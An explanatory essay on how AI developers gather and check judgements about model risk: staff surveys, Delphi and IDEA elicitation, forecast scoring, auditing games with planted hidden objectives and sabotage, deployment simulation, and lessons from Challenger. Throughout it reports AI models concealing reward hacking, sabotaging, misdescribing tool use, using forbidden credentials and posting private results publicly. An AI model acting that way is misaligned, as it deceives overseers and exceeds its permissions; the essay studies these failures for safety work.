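Anthropic also had evidence from outside the survey. It reported in the system card that Opus 4.6 had failed many real research tasks that an entry-level human would have found straightforward. A few dozen documented failures of this kind, with a count of how often they happened, would probably have persuaded an outside reader more than the 16 answers did, because they would describe what the model had done, while the answers were predictions about tools nobody had built yet.

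### What Anthropic did with later models

Anthropic asked 18 employees about its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolding. If these are five different people, they make up 28% of respondents, close to the 31% who first answered this way about Opus 4.6. Anthropic suspected that clarifying conversations would again lower the numbers, but this time it did not hold any and used the original answers as the result.

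Letting the original answers stand was an improvement, but predicting how the worried employees would have changed their minds discounted their answers without asking them. The answers also mattered less by then, because Anthropic had moved the threshold. Its revised policy set the threshold at a model that could substitute for all of its researchers and engineers, or compress two years of AI progress into one. A model could replace an entry-level researcher and still be far from doing either.

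The decision on Mythos Preview rested mainly on the judgement of one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched how research was going. Anthropic thinks this judgement was well informed but admits that its basis is hard to explain to others. It tried to explain it by publishing examples of the model's failures. In one, a user caught four factual errors in a technical tutorial Mythos Preview had written, and more turned up after the user asked for a check. In another, the model reran identical code in about 160 experiments to try to get a lucky measurement.

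An outsider can assess these examples in a way that nobody can assess an officer's overall impression. But Anthropic chose them because they seemed representative and were easy to share, so they can't show how often the model fails. Anthropic also measured how quickly its models' general capabilities were rising, and found that the rate had increased by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where in the series the comparison started. The company attributed the acceleration to causes other than AI doing the research, and said only that it was moderately less confident than before that the threshold was still out of reach.

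In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 was well below the company's human engineers and that the model's capabilities were on the expected trendline. It said METR's testing was consistent with this. It reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5.1. Outside testing is a valuable addition because METR's results do not depend on the impressions of the people who built the model.

### Rewriting the question

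A developer that still needs its employees' opinions can ask for them in a better way. Here is one possible version of the Opus 4.6 question, with an invented allowance for work on tools:

> Suppose your team gave Claude Opus 4.6 the work it would otherwise give a newly hired entry-level researcher over three months. The model would have the same documents and access as that person. Before it starts, two engineers may spend up to four weeks improving its tools. What is the probability, from 0% to 100%, that it would do the work at least as well as a typical entry-level researcher, with no more help from colleagues?

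"Drop-in replacement" could mean a model that handles most of the tasks or one that handles the whole job, and this version specifies the whole job. It also replaces "modest" improvements with an amount of work that two people would understand the same way. A respondent can answer 1%, 10% or 45%. METR had suggested either an open percentage or at least an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)".

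The survey's title should be just as plain, such as "Survey on research work with Opus 4.6", and the introduction can tell employees that high and low answers are equally useful. Staff should get a separate question about the model with its present tools, so readers can distinguish doubts about the model from optimism about scaffolding. A third question could cover METR's worry about acceleration by asking for the probability that the model would let the company make a year's progress in six months.

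Respondents should also record how long they have used the model and which version. Anthropic noted that some of its survey respondents' experience was with earlier snapshots. Recording both would make it easy to check, for instance, whether the people with the most experience of the final model gave the highest estimates.

If staff answer in percentages, the company can combine their answers without losing the worrying ones. Suppose eleven employees answer 2% and five answer 40%. All 16 answers are below 50%, so Anthropic's form would have produced a result of zero. The average is about 14%. The median is only 2%, so reporting it alone would leave out the five employees' concern almost as completely as the original form did. The company should therefore decide before the survey how it will combine the estimates and what result would count as failing to rule the threshold out. It should also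 publish the whole spread.

### Two rounds of estimates

Even with clearer wording, developers still need to talk to respondents, because some will know things that others don't. Anthropic's mistake was to talk only to employees who gave worrying answers and then base its headline result of 0 of 16 on what they said afterwards. Expert elicitation, a set procedure for getting probability estimates from knowledgeable people, usually addresses this selective follow-up by having everyone estimate twice.

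Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method, the oldest well-known structured way to collect expert judgement, in the 1950s. Experts answer privately, a coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts answer again, often for several rounds. The answers are anonymous because people may otherwise follow the most senior or most talkative member of the group.

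*An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), by Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, describes an early trial in which seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American munitions production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After five questionnaires, the range was 167 to 360. Their estimates converged, but nobody could check the answer, so the trial could not show that they had become more accurate. Agreement among a developer's staff does not show accuracy either, since they might converge simply because they are tired of arguing or have seen what most of their colleagues think.

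The results are more encouraging in studies with checkable answers, which Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999). Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of separate estimates in twelve studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. But many of these studies used students answering general-knowledge questions, so they are only indirect evidence about specialists judging a new technology.

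The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) keeps the private estimates but lets participants talk between rounds. Participants first study the question and give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate. They then see each other's figures without names and discuss the reasons behind them. A facilitator encourages them to look for counterarguments and clear up differences in how they read the question. Participants don't have to reach agreement. They each give a second estimate in private, and the facilitator combines these with a formula.

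Hemming, Walshe and colleagues tested the protocol in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018). They divided 76 people into eight groups, asked them to predict 14 quantities about the Great Barrier Reef, and later compared the predictions with the outcomes. A group's combined estimate was almost always more accurate than those of its individual members. The second round improved both individual and group estimates, partly because the discussion removed ambiguities in the questions. The last point is probably the most relevant finding for Anthropic's survey, in which ambiguity seems to have been the main problem.

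A developer could run the procedure in a few days. Somebody with no stake in the launch should first test the question by asking two or three colleagues to explain what they think it means. Everyone on the panel then gets the same information, including results unfavourable to the company. Mowshowitz hopes that the employees who answered Anthropic's survey all knew about the experimental scaffold that had more than doubled the model's score. This procedure would make sure that everyone answering had been told about such a result.

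Each person writes down a first estimate and the reasons for it before seeing anyone else's. The organiser circulates all the estimates and reasons without names, and the panel discusses them. The people who gave 1% have to explain their estimates as fully as those who gave 45%. Then everyone makes a second estimate in private. The table shows an example with an invented panel of five.

| Panel member | First estimate | Second estimate | Reason for the change |
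|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure engineer | 2% | 8% | Had underrated what the experimental scaffold could do |
| Heavy user of the model | 45% | 25% | Had been thinking only of well-defined tasks |
| Alignment researcher | 5% | 5% | No change |
| Internal evaluator | 10% | 15% | Heard of long tasks that the model had completed |
| Research manager | 1% | 5% | Had assumed that the model would keep its present tools |
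| Average | 12.6% | 11.6% | |

The heavy user became less worried, like Anthropic's five respondents, but three others became more worried and the average hardly changed. If the organiser had spoken only to the heavy user, the average would have fallen to 8.6% and the company would not have learned why its other estimates were too low.

The company should keep the estimates from both before and after the discussion, so that readers can see whether the discussion changed people's minds through new information or just led them to conform. If one of five panel members drops out between rounds, the organiser should leave that person's second estimate blank, and can show their first estimate next to the other four second-round estimates.

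### Giving some people's estimates more weight

The average in the table gives all five people equal weight, as if they were equally good judges. In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), Roger Cooke instead proposed weighting experts by how well they answer test questions. The organiser knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, each expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true answer 90% of the time.

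Cooke's method scores each expert's answers for calibration and informativeness. Calibration measures whether the true values fall inside the expert's ranges as often as they should. Informativeness measures how narrow the ranges are, since anyone can capture the true value by giving a very wide range. Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and an expert whose calibration is too poor gets no weight.

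AI developers have plenty of material for such questions. For instance, before evaluators release their results, the organiser could ask staff how many of 45 hard programming problems the final model will solve on average. Opus 4.6 solved about 21 on average. An answer of "between 18 and 26" would increase the weight given to a person's judgement, while "between 40 and 44" would reduce it.

The best evidence for weighting experts by their performance on test questions comes from Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke's *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), which covers 33 professional studies. They calculated weights from some of the test questions and checked the results on the others. Performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies on a score that combines calibration and informativeness.

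Weighting improved one part of that score but worsened the other, though. With weights based on 80% of the test questions, the weighted estimates were about twice as informative as equally weighted ones, but only about 75% as well calibrated. That trade-off may suit an engineer who needs a usable range, but it could be a bad one for a developer trying to rule out a catastrophe, because the narrower range misses the truth more often. The weights can also end up concentrated on one or two people, even in a panel of 16.

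Someone may also predict test scores very well but have no idea whether a model could cope with three months of ambiguous research, and no set of quick questions can fully test that second kind of judgement. Equal weights are therefore a sensible default for a developer's first panels. The test questions are still worth asking, because the answers show whether staff tend to give ranges that are too narrow and, over time, build the record that any later weighting would depend on.

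### Language models as the panel

Barrett and colleagues propose a cheaper panel that uses a language model in place of human experts. They ran a Delphi procedure with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each copy received one of 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or regulatory analyst, and gave a probability. The copies then received a summary of all the answers and estimated again. The procedure stopped when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds.

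The researchers tried this on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. They chose questions from after December 2023 because the model's knowledge ended in October 2023. The panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the site's human forecasters, even though the humans sometimes had more than six months of extra news. The copies also tended to be wrong on the questions where they disagreed most, but that result fell just short of statistical significance.

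The calibration result is limited evidence of the panel's forecasting skill, because the panel gave more moderate probabilities than the humans did, and a cautious forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. For example, if the answer to half of a set of questions turns out to be yes, someone who answers 50% to all of them is perfectly calibrated but hasn't separated the likely events from the unlikely ones. Before relying on the panel, a developer would need to check whether it gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

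Fifty copies of one model are also much less independent than 50 people. Assigning one copy the role of economist and another the role of futurist changes their style more than their knowledge, so if the model has a false belief about cybersecurity, most of the panel will probably share it. Barrett and colleagues gave more weight to copies whose estimates changed little from round to round, but a copy can stick to an inaccurate estimate.

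They value the method mainly because others can repeat and inspect it. A reviewer can put the same question to the same panel again, but can't repeat a survey of 16 employees as they were in a particular week of February. That is a real advantage, but it doesn't make the estimate accurate. They think a mixed panel of people and models would do much better, with models supplying forecasts and reasons that people then correct using newer information and specialist knowledge.

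The most promising use of models seems to be producing a long list of doubts for the panel to read before the discussion, while only people's estimates count towards the result. A developer should be particularly careful not to count estimates from the model under assessment or a closely related model, since any flaw the panel is looking for might also affect that model's estimates.

Language models might be most helpful on questions that employees find awkward to answer. The safety case that Barrett and colleagues studied included the claim that the developer would take its system offline within a day if the main safety claim turned out to be false. Estimating how likely this is requires judging whether executives would accept the consequences of a shutdown. Staff know these executives, but may hesitate to write down that they expect them to delay, for fear of losing their jobs. A language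 model doesn't face that risk, but it has little information about how the executives behave in private.

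## Checking how reliable the judges are

A developer can't tell how far to trust estimates from employees or language models until it has compared some of them with what happened. Few people have counted how often the things they call 90% likely turn out to be true, so neither they nor their managers know how reliable their "90% sure" is.

### Keeping a forecast log

A team can check how reliable its judges are with little effort by keeping a forecast log. Before each test, evaluators write down the result they expect and how likely they think it is. Afterwards, someone records the result and scores the forecast. Evaluators run many tests before each launch, so the log grows much faster than the company's record of launches.

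The usual measure is the Brier score. For each forecast, the scorer takes the stated probability, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and squares the difference. The average over all forecasts is the score, and lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. (Some researchers also add the squared error for the event not happening, which doubles every figure.)

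Suppose an evaluator makes ten forecasts at 90% and seven come true. The penalty is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 for each correct forecast and 0.9² = 0.81 for each of the three misses. The penalties total 2.5 and average 0.25, which is no better than answering 50% every time. If the evaluator had said 70% for the same ten events, the penalty would have been 0.09 for each correct forecast and 0.49 for each miss, for an average of 0.21.

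More generally, if events happen with frequency q and a forecaster always says p, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The (p − q)² part is the penalty for poor calibration, here 0.2² = 0.04. Forecasters minimise it by stating the probability they actually believe. They can reduce the remaining 0.21 only by distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't, an ability researchers call resolution. An evaluator who gave 90% to the seven events that happened and 30% to the three that didn't would score 0.034.

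Ten forecasts are too few to show that an evaluator is overconfident. A perfectly calibrated evaluator who makes ten independent forecasts at 90% confidence would still get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time. Over 100 such forecasts, the same evaluator would usually be right between 84 and 96 times, and would almost never be right only 70 times. A team may therefore want to pool its members' forecasts at first, though ten people predicting the same test result do not provide ten independent forecasts.

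A real log would mix different probabilities. This invented one belongs to an evaluator of the coding agent.

| Forecast written before the test | Probability | Result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No destructive action in 3,000 tasks | 80% | Two destructive actions | 0.64 |
| A score of at least 60% on a debugging test | 70% | 66% | 0.09 |
| Red-teamers get past the new filter within 40 hours | 60% | They needed 11 hours | 0.16 |
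| The grader catches at least 18 of 20 planted failures | 90% | It caught 19 | 0.01 |

The average is 0.225, and most of it comes from one reassuring forecast that was wrong. One such miss means little, but if most of a team's surprises over a year are bad news about safety, its judges tend to overestimate safety, and the company should adjust their estimates to correct for this.

An evaluator can score very well by predicting only near-certain results, so scores are comparable only between people who answered the same questions. Scoring a simple rule alongside the staff, such as "the new model will do as well as the last one", also helps, because evaluators who can't beat it add little. The same log could supply the test questions for Cooke's method of weighting experts.

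### What training and feedback can do

Weather forecasters, who learn by the next day whether they were right, are the standard example of well-calibrated professionals. A four-year series of tournaments in forecasting world politics, sponsored by the US intelligence community, provides better measurements of what training adds. In *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues describe how their team, the Good Judgment Project, won by beating the simple average of the crowd's forecasts. The project trained its volunteers, had them work in teams and prediction markets, put the best into elite groups and combined the forecasts with an algorithm.

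*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with an untrained group. According to Collins, in *Better forecasting*, the forecasters learned either probabilistic reasoning or how to work through scenarios, including best and worst cases. Collins calls the result a rare exception because there is little evidence that directly training people to overcome their biases improves their decisions.

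A gain of that size would lower the overconfident evaluator's 0.25 to between 0.22 and 0.235. Saying 70% instead of 90% lowered it by 16%. So an hour's training is useful, but a badly overconfident evaluator may gain more from seeing their own results.

Mellers et al. (2014) report that training, collaboration and tracking (grouping the best forecasters together) all improved both calibration and resolution. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) adds that forecasters who deliberated longer and updated their estimates more often were more accurate, and that the best of them treated forecasting as a skill that takes deliberate practice. The 2015 findings are weaker evidence about what a company should do, because diligent people may both update more and forecast better, so requiring everyone to revise their estimates weekly might not make them more accurate.

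Some organisations already train their staff in calibration. Open Philanthropy's *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* describes how the grant-maker worked with developers on a calibration game for its employees and released it to the public. An AI developer could train its staff this way in an afternoon. The tournament results are only a rough guide to how much evaluators would improve, because predicting elections is different from predicting how a model will behave.

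### Blind tests on models with a planted flaw

Evaluators may predict test results very well and still miss a flaw that the tests don't reveal. A company can use auditing games to measure how often this happens. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a flaw, and another team investigates the model without knowing what the flaw is.

In 2025, Anthropic ran an auditing game in which four teams of human investigators looked for a flaw the company had planted in a model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that Anthropic trained the model to exploit systematic biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective.

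People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built AI agents that could play it repeatedly. Its paper *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent solved the 2025 game 13% of the time, partly because it tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agents, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

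The agents succeeded largely because they had interpretability tools and could search the training data. In one run, an agent suspected that the model recommended bottled water too often after using interpretability tools, then confirmed it. A reviewer who can only chat with a model doesn't have those leads, so a detection rate from auditors with full access is a poor guide to what such a reviewer would find.

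*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) describes a game that tested a procedure close to Anthropic's real one. The researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed in two versions with no such training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts for each audit. Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's pre-release audits, then had two hours to decide which models had been trained to sabotage.

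He identified all five models correctly. He put the chance that each saboteur was trying to sabotage Anthropic above 97%, and the chance for each of the other two below 50%. His Brier score was therefore at most about 0.10. If it was close to 0.10, that was almost entirely because of the two harmless models, which misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do and gave him some reason for suspicion.

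The automated agent would have caught only one of the three saboteurs by itself. It almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but lost that evidence when it condensed thousands of transcripts into a report and average scores. Bowman found the other two by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. A leader who approves a release after reading only the summary could miss evidence in the same way.

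Catching three out of three is encouraging, but the sample is tiny. An auditor who misses as many as 63% of such models would still catch three in a row 5% of the time. The auditor also knew he was looking for sabotage. In an ordinary audit, nobody knows what kind of flaw the model has, and the last several models may have had none worth reporting.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) reports that in the company's most recent exercise, its audit missed a planted flaw that appeared only in circumstances that were rare in testing and internal use. Monitoring did detect the behaviour. Anthropic says its audits caught the misaligned models in all the earlier exercises, but that is generous, because in one of them the automated audit found seven of the ten models with planted quirks.

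### From detection rates to likelihood ratios

Auditing games provide an estimate of how often flawed models pass an audit. If auditors detect 58% of flawed models, for example, the other 42% pass. Judges need this rate to calculate the likelihood ratio of a clean audit.

The largest set of estimates comes from *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026). They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each one 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

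The agent found the behaviour 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0% of the time with the best tool, in which a helper model wrote varied passages for the target to continue. Its average success rate across tools was 22.2% on the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the more effective training against confessing.

The table converts these rates into likelihood ratios. It uses the same assumptions as the earlier examples, that 95% of sound models would pass and that judges initially put the probability of a flaw at 10%.

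| Audit | Flawed models that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability of a flaw after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best tool | 42.0% | 0.44 | 4.7% |
| Ordinary chat | 64.5% | 0.68 | 7.0% |
| Hardest models, average across tools | 77.8% | 0.82 | 8.3% |

Even with the best tool, a clean audit only halves the probability of a flaw. A real audit should do better, since it would use a stronger model and human investigators. But the calculation assumes that 95% of sound models pass, and AuditBench can't test this because all 56 of its models have a planted behaviour. An agent allowed ten guesses could name several faults in a sound model. If only 64.5% of sound models passed the audit by chat, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and a pass would leave the probability of a flaw unchanged.

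A developer that wants a usable ratio should therefore include plenty of sound models in its exercises and count the false alarms. It should also run the whole procedure, including the meeting where someone decides whether a finding is serious, because auditors who find the evidence but leave it out of the final report haven't caught the flaw.

Giving an auditor more tools doesn't always help. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent summaries from another automated auditor, its success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%, because it followed that auditor's leads instead of exploring independently. Staff who receive a colleague's report before they look at a model could make the same mistake, and a company could test this by giving the report to only half of them.

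### Comparing predictions with behaviour after release

A developer can also test its judgment on a model whose flaws nobody planted. It can predict before release how often the model will misbehave, then count after release how often it actually did. OpenAI has done this by having the new model continue real conversations from an older model and using the share of bad replies as its forecast.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4 they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from disallowed sexual content to deceiving users about tool use. The median error across the releases was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the true rate was 10 in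 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

In 13 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 12 times, while OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts did so 7 times. The usual tests were close to guessing, which is a problem because developers often use such tests to argue that a new model is safer than the old one.

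For GPT-5.4, a simpler method was harder to beat. Assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially. Developers most need a forecast when a rate changes substantially, but they don't know beforehand which rates will.

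The worst error also made the model look safer than it was. In "calculator hacking", the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted it in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies and found it in 35.2, about 21 times as many. Scoring the forecast allowed them to look for the cause. They reran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations and concluded that most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the actual product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

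OpenAI's summary says the company pre-registered the GPT-5.4 predictions. The paper specifies that the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the real rates, but used a version of the method they had updated after the model's release. This was still a blind test of the method, but OpenAI could not have used those exact predictions to decide whether to release GPT-5.4. A developer's own log should have entries dated before the launch.

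The same AI graders counted misbehaviour before and after release. If they overlook some kind of deception, they will overlook it both times, and the forecast will look accurate. A company can reduce this problem by having people read a random sample of real conversations and checking the forecasts against users' complaints and incident reports.

### Frequent outcomes and rare catastrophes

All these methods depend on outcomes that happen often enough to be counted. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations. If 500 million people each had one conversation a week, that failure would happen about 50 times a week.

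The Brier score is almost useless for judging estimates of catastrophic risk. Suppose an evaluator puts the risk of a disaster at 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 100. The expected penalty for being wrong by a factor of 100, using the formula above, is (0.0001 − 0.01)², or about 0.0001. Calling a 70% event 90% likely carries an expected penalty about 400 times as large. Other scoring rules penalize underestimating a rare risk more heavily, but mostly after the disaster has happened.

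A record of safe launches is also weak evidence that the judges are reliable. If each launch carried a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe, the chance of 20 launches without one would be 99.8%. If the risk were 1 in 100, the chance would still be 82%. A company that underestimated the risk by a factor of 100 would therefore probably still get through 20 launches without a catastrophe.

Auditing games partly get around this, because a developer can plant a flaw that would rarely arise naturally and see whether its staff find it. But both Anthropic and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted flaws may be unlike natural ones. Training a model for one narrow behaviour tends to change a small, recognisable part of its internal workings, which may make the flaw easier to find than one that emerged gradually throughout training. In AuditBench, average detection ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending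 only on how the researchers had trained the models, and nobody knows which kind of planted flaw a natural one would resemble.

Anthropic came closer to a natural flaw when it used realistic variants of its production training to make four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 subtly misaligned. Its automated audit rated all four worse than comparable models, and a brief manual review found serious deception in each. The review also found milder problems in all four comparison models, so here too the false alarms need as much attention as the detections.

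A good forecasting record shows that a judge uses probabilities consistently, notices when they don't know something and changes their mind when results surprise them. Someone without those habits is unlikely to be reliable about catastrophes. But a judge also needs to know how a catastrophe would come about, and an evaluator who has made 500 accurate predictions about coding tests has had no feedback on that.

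A developer learns more from an evaluator's bad forecasting record than from a good one. If the evaluator's 90% forecasts come true only 70% of the time, the developer has a strong reason to discount the evaluator's 99.9% confidence that a model won't cause a disaster. That reason would disappear if the forecasts came true 90% of the time, but the developer would still need other evidence to support the 99.9% figure.

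Staff can partly check their judgment by forecasting visible events that might come before a disaster, such as how often a coding agent will try a command outside its permissions next month. These events happen often enough for staff to score the forecasts, and a team that keeps underestimating them should put less trust in its estimates of larger risks. Even if the forecasts are accurate, the team still has to argue that such events would come before a disaster.

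## How familiarity with a model changes judgement of it

An evaluator who has worked with a model for months will usually predict its next test results better than a newcomer. But the evaluator can also become worse at recognising danger, because a strange result that recurs without doing harm stops seeming strange.

### What people close to a model know

Outsiders' difficulties show how much evaluators learn from daily contact with a model. In July and August 2026, three investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they mistook PHASEONE, a word that appeared often in the agents' messages, for a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Their early data was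 also incomplete, and they had to ask OpenAI's staff how the company had put it together.

People who use a model every day know which tasks it usually fails, so they notice when it suddenly passes one. They may also remember that a similar improvement last year came from a broken grader. An outsider with the same table of scores would have no reason to check the result.

### The Challenger launches

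On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one booster rocket, letting hot gas escape. Engineers had known for more than four years that hot gas was damaging these seals, but had kept approving launches. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan attributed this to normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong.

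The design of the space shuttle's boosters allowed for no damage to their seals. When the second shuttle flight returned in November 1981 with a partly eroded seal, engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, studied the damage. They concluded that a seal could lose more material and still hold, and that a second seal would take over if the first failed, so they accepted the risk. Vaughan describes a cycle in which engineers noticed a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence, accepted the risk and launched. The safe return then gave them a reason to accept similar damage on the next flight.

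The signs got worse in 1985. After the coldest launch so far, that January, engineers found that soot had blown past a joint's primary seal. After an April flight, they found that the primary seal in another joint had burned through and its backup was damaged. NASA then imposed a formal constraint on launches, but waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last. The night before that launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying in such cold weather. They couldn't prove that launching was unsafe, and their managers overruled them.

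Vaughan argues that most of the people involved followed the rules and sincerely believed the shuttle was safe to fly. If she is right, a developer can't protect itself just by hiring honest and competent staff.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one. The programme, which ended in 2011, lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

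Feynman also attacked the argument that the seals had a safety factor of three because erosion had gone only a third of the way through them. He compared this to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under a load it should carry easily. The bridge's design has already failed, because there should have been no crack, so the bridge doesn't have a safety factor of three.

The same reasoning applies to a model that breaks a rule without doing harm. Suppose that during a test the coding agent uses a colleague's credentials, which its instructions forbid, but changes nothing. Staff had expected the agent not to do this, so they understand it less well than they thought, even though they may feel reassured that the remaining safeguards worked.

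Accepting an anomaly isn't always a mistake, because no complex system behaves exactly as its designers expect. Vaughan studied a case that ended in disaster, so her book can't show how often accepting anomalies ends harmlessly. Whether it is a mistake depends on whether staff know why the anomaly happened and what would make it worse. NASA's engineers could estimate how much of a seal would erode, but they didn't understand well enough how cold affected it.

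### Trusting automation that usually works

People can also stop looking for warning signs. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed experiments on this in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). In one, volunteers flew a simulated aircraft by hand while an automated system monitored the engines and occasionally missed a fault. They caught about 33% of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it kept changing. Across the experiments, complacency appeared mainly when other tasks competed for people's attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and practice alone did not overcome it.

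Some researchers object to the word "complacency" because it is sensible to check a reliable system less often than an unreliable one. That is a fair defence of the volunteers, but it doesn't help a developer if the one fault everyone misses causes serious harm.

One possible default for the coding agent was to have employees approve every command that deletes something. This relies on the kind of attention that failed in the experiments. An employee who has approved 2,000 sensible deletions while trying to finish other work may not notice that the next one is wrong. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found that people who had experienced a few failures in training checked the system's later advice more thoroughly, although some still followed it when it was wrong. A developer could likewise occasionally insert a bad command, block it from running, and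 count how many employees approve it.

### What months of daily use can show

Suppose 500 employees share the coding agent's 50,000 tasks a week equally, and the agent takes a destructive action in 1 in 10,000 tasks, exactly at the claimed limit. Over three months the agent would take about 65 destructive actions, but only about 12% of employees would encounter at least one. The other 88% could truthfully say they had used the agent every day for three months without seeing a destructive action.

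The company can learn much more by pooling its employees' experience, provided they notice failures and report them. If the agent conceals its failures so well that staff notice only one in 100, the company should expect fewer than one report in three months. If a behaviour appears only in circumstances that never arise at work, daily use can't reveal it. For flaws like these, three months without noticed problems has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

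People who are busy with other things can miss even visible failures. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic's employees noticed a few cases of the model behaving recklessly, such as using login tokens it had come across. The older Opus 4.5 found more cases when Anthropic had it search transcripts of coding work.

Daily use is much better at revealing failures than at proving that there are none. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes a model that OpenAI withdrew from internal use after several incidents. In one, it ignored instructions to keep its test results private and posted them publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. An OpenAI employee wrote that it "bodes quite well for safety" that the company had taken down "a well loved system" at some cost to its own research. This is fair,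 since OpenAI withdrew the model even though people were fond of it. But the company seems to have taken at least ten weeks to tell the public about the GitHub incident, and in the meantime it celebrated the same model's mathematics.

### "No worse than its predecessor"

Once staff know a model well, they tend to judge the next one against it. Anthropic wrote that, compared with Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 had a "comparably low rate of overall misaligned behavior". Opus 4.6 was better at concealing sabotage and more likely to overstep when operating a computer, but Anthropic did not think either change was large enough to affect its decision to release the model.

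It makes sense to compare a new model with the old model because staff and customers have used it for months and know more about the old model's failures than they could learn from any set of tests. Running both models on the same tests also reduces the effect of some faults in the tests.

The standard can drift, though. Suppose each new model fails 20% more often than the last. In 100,000 test tasks, evaluators might see 12 failures instead of 10. That difference could easily be due to chance, so they could honestly call every model no worse than its predecessor. After six such steps, the failure rate would have roughly tripled, from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 3,300. The standard of NASA's engineers drifted similarly when they judged each damaged seal against the damage they had already accepted.

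Harm can grow even if the failure rate stays constant. If employees give a new model ten times as many tasks, they should expect ten times as many failures, and a more capable model may do more damage with each failure.

A developer can limit the drift by judging every model against the same absolute limit and by keeping one old model as a permanent reference. When staff introduce new tests, they also need to run the reference model on them, or they will lose the long-term comparison. Anthropic introduced harder safeguard tests for Opus 4.6, for example, because models were close to saturating the old ones.

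### Models that work on their own tests

As staff come to trust a model, they give it more work, which can include work on its own evaluation, as it did with Opus 4.6. In that model's system card, Anthropic warns that as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. Parasuraman and Manzey found something very similar in people who supervise automation while busy with something else.

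Anthropic thought the risk was small partly because models trained in its usual way are unlikely to have dangerous, coherent aims. This argument from familiarity depends on Opus 4.6 resembling earlier models, so it weakens whenever the training or the model's abilities change substantially.

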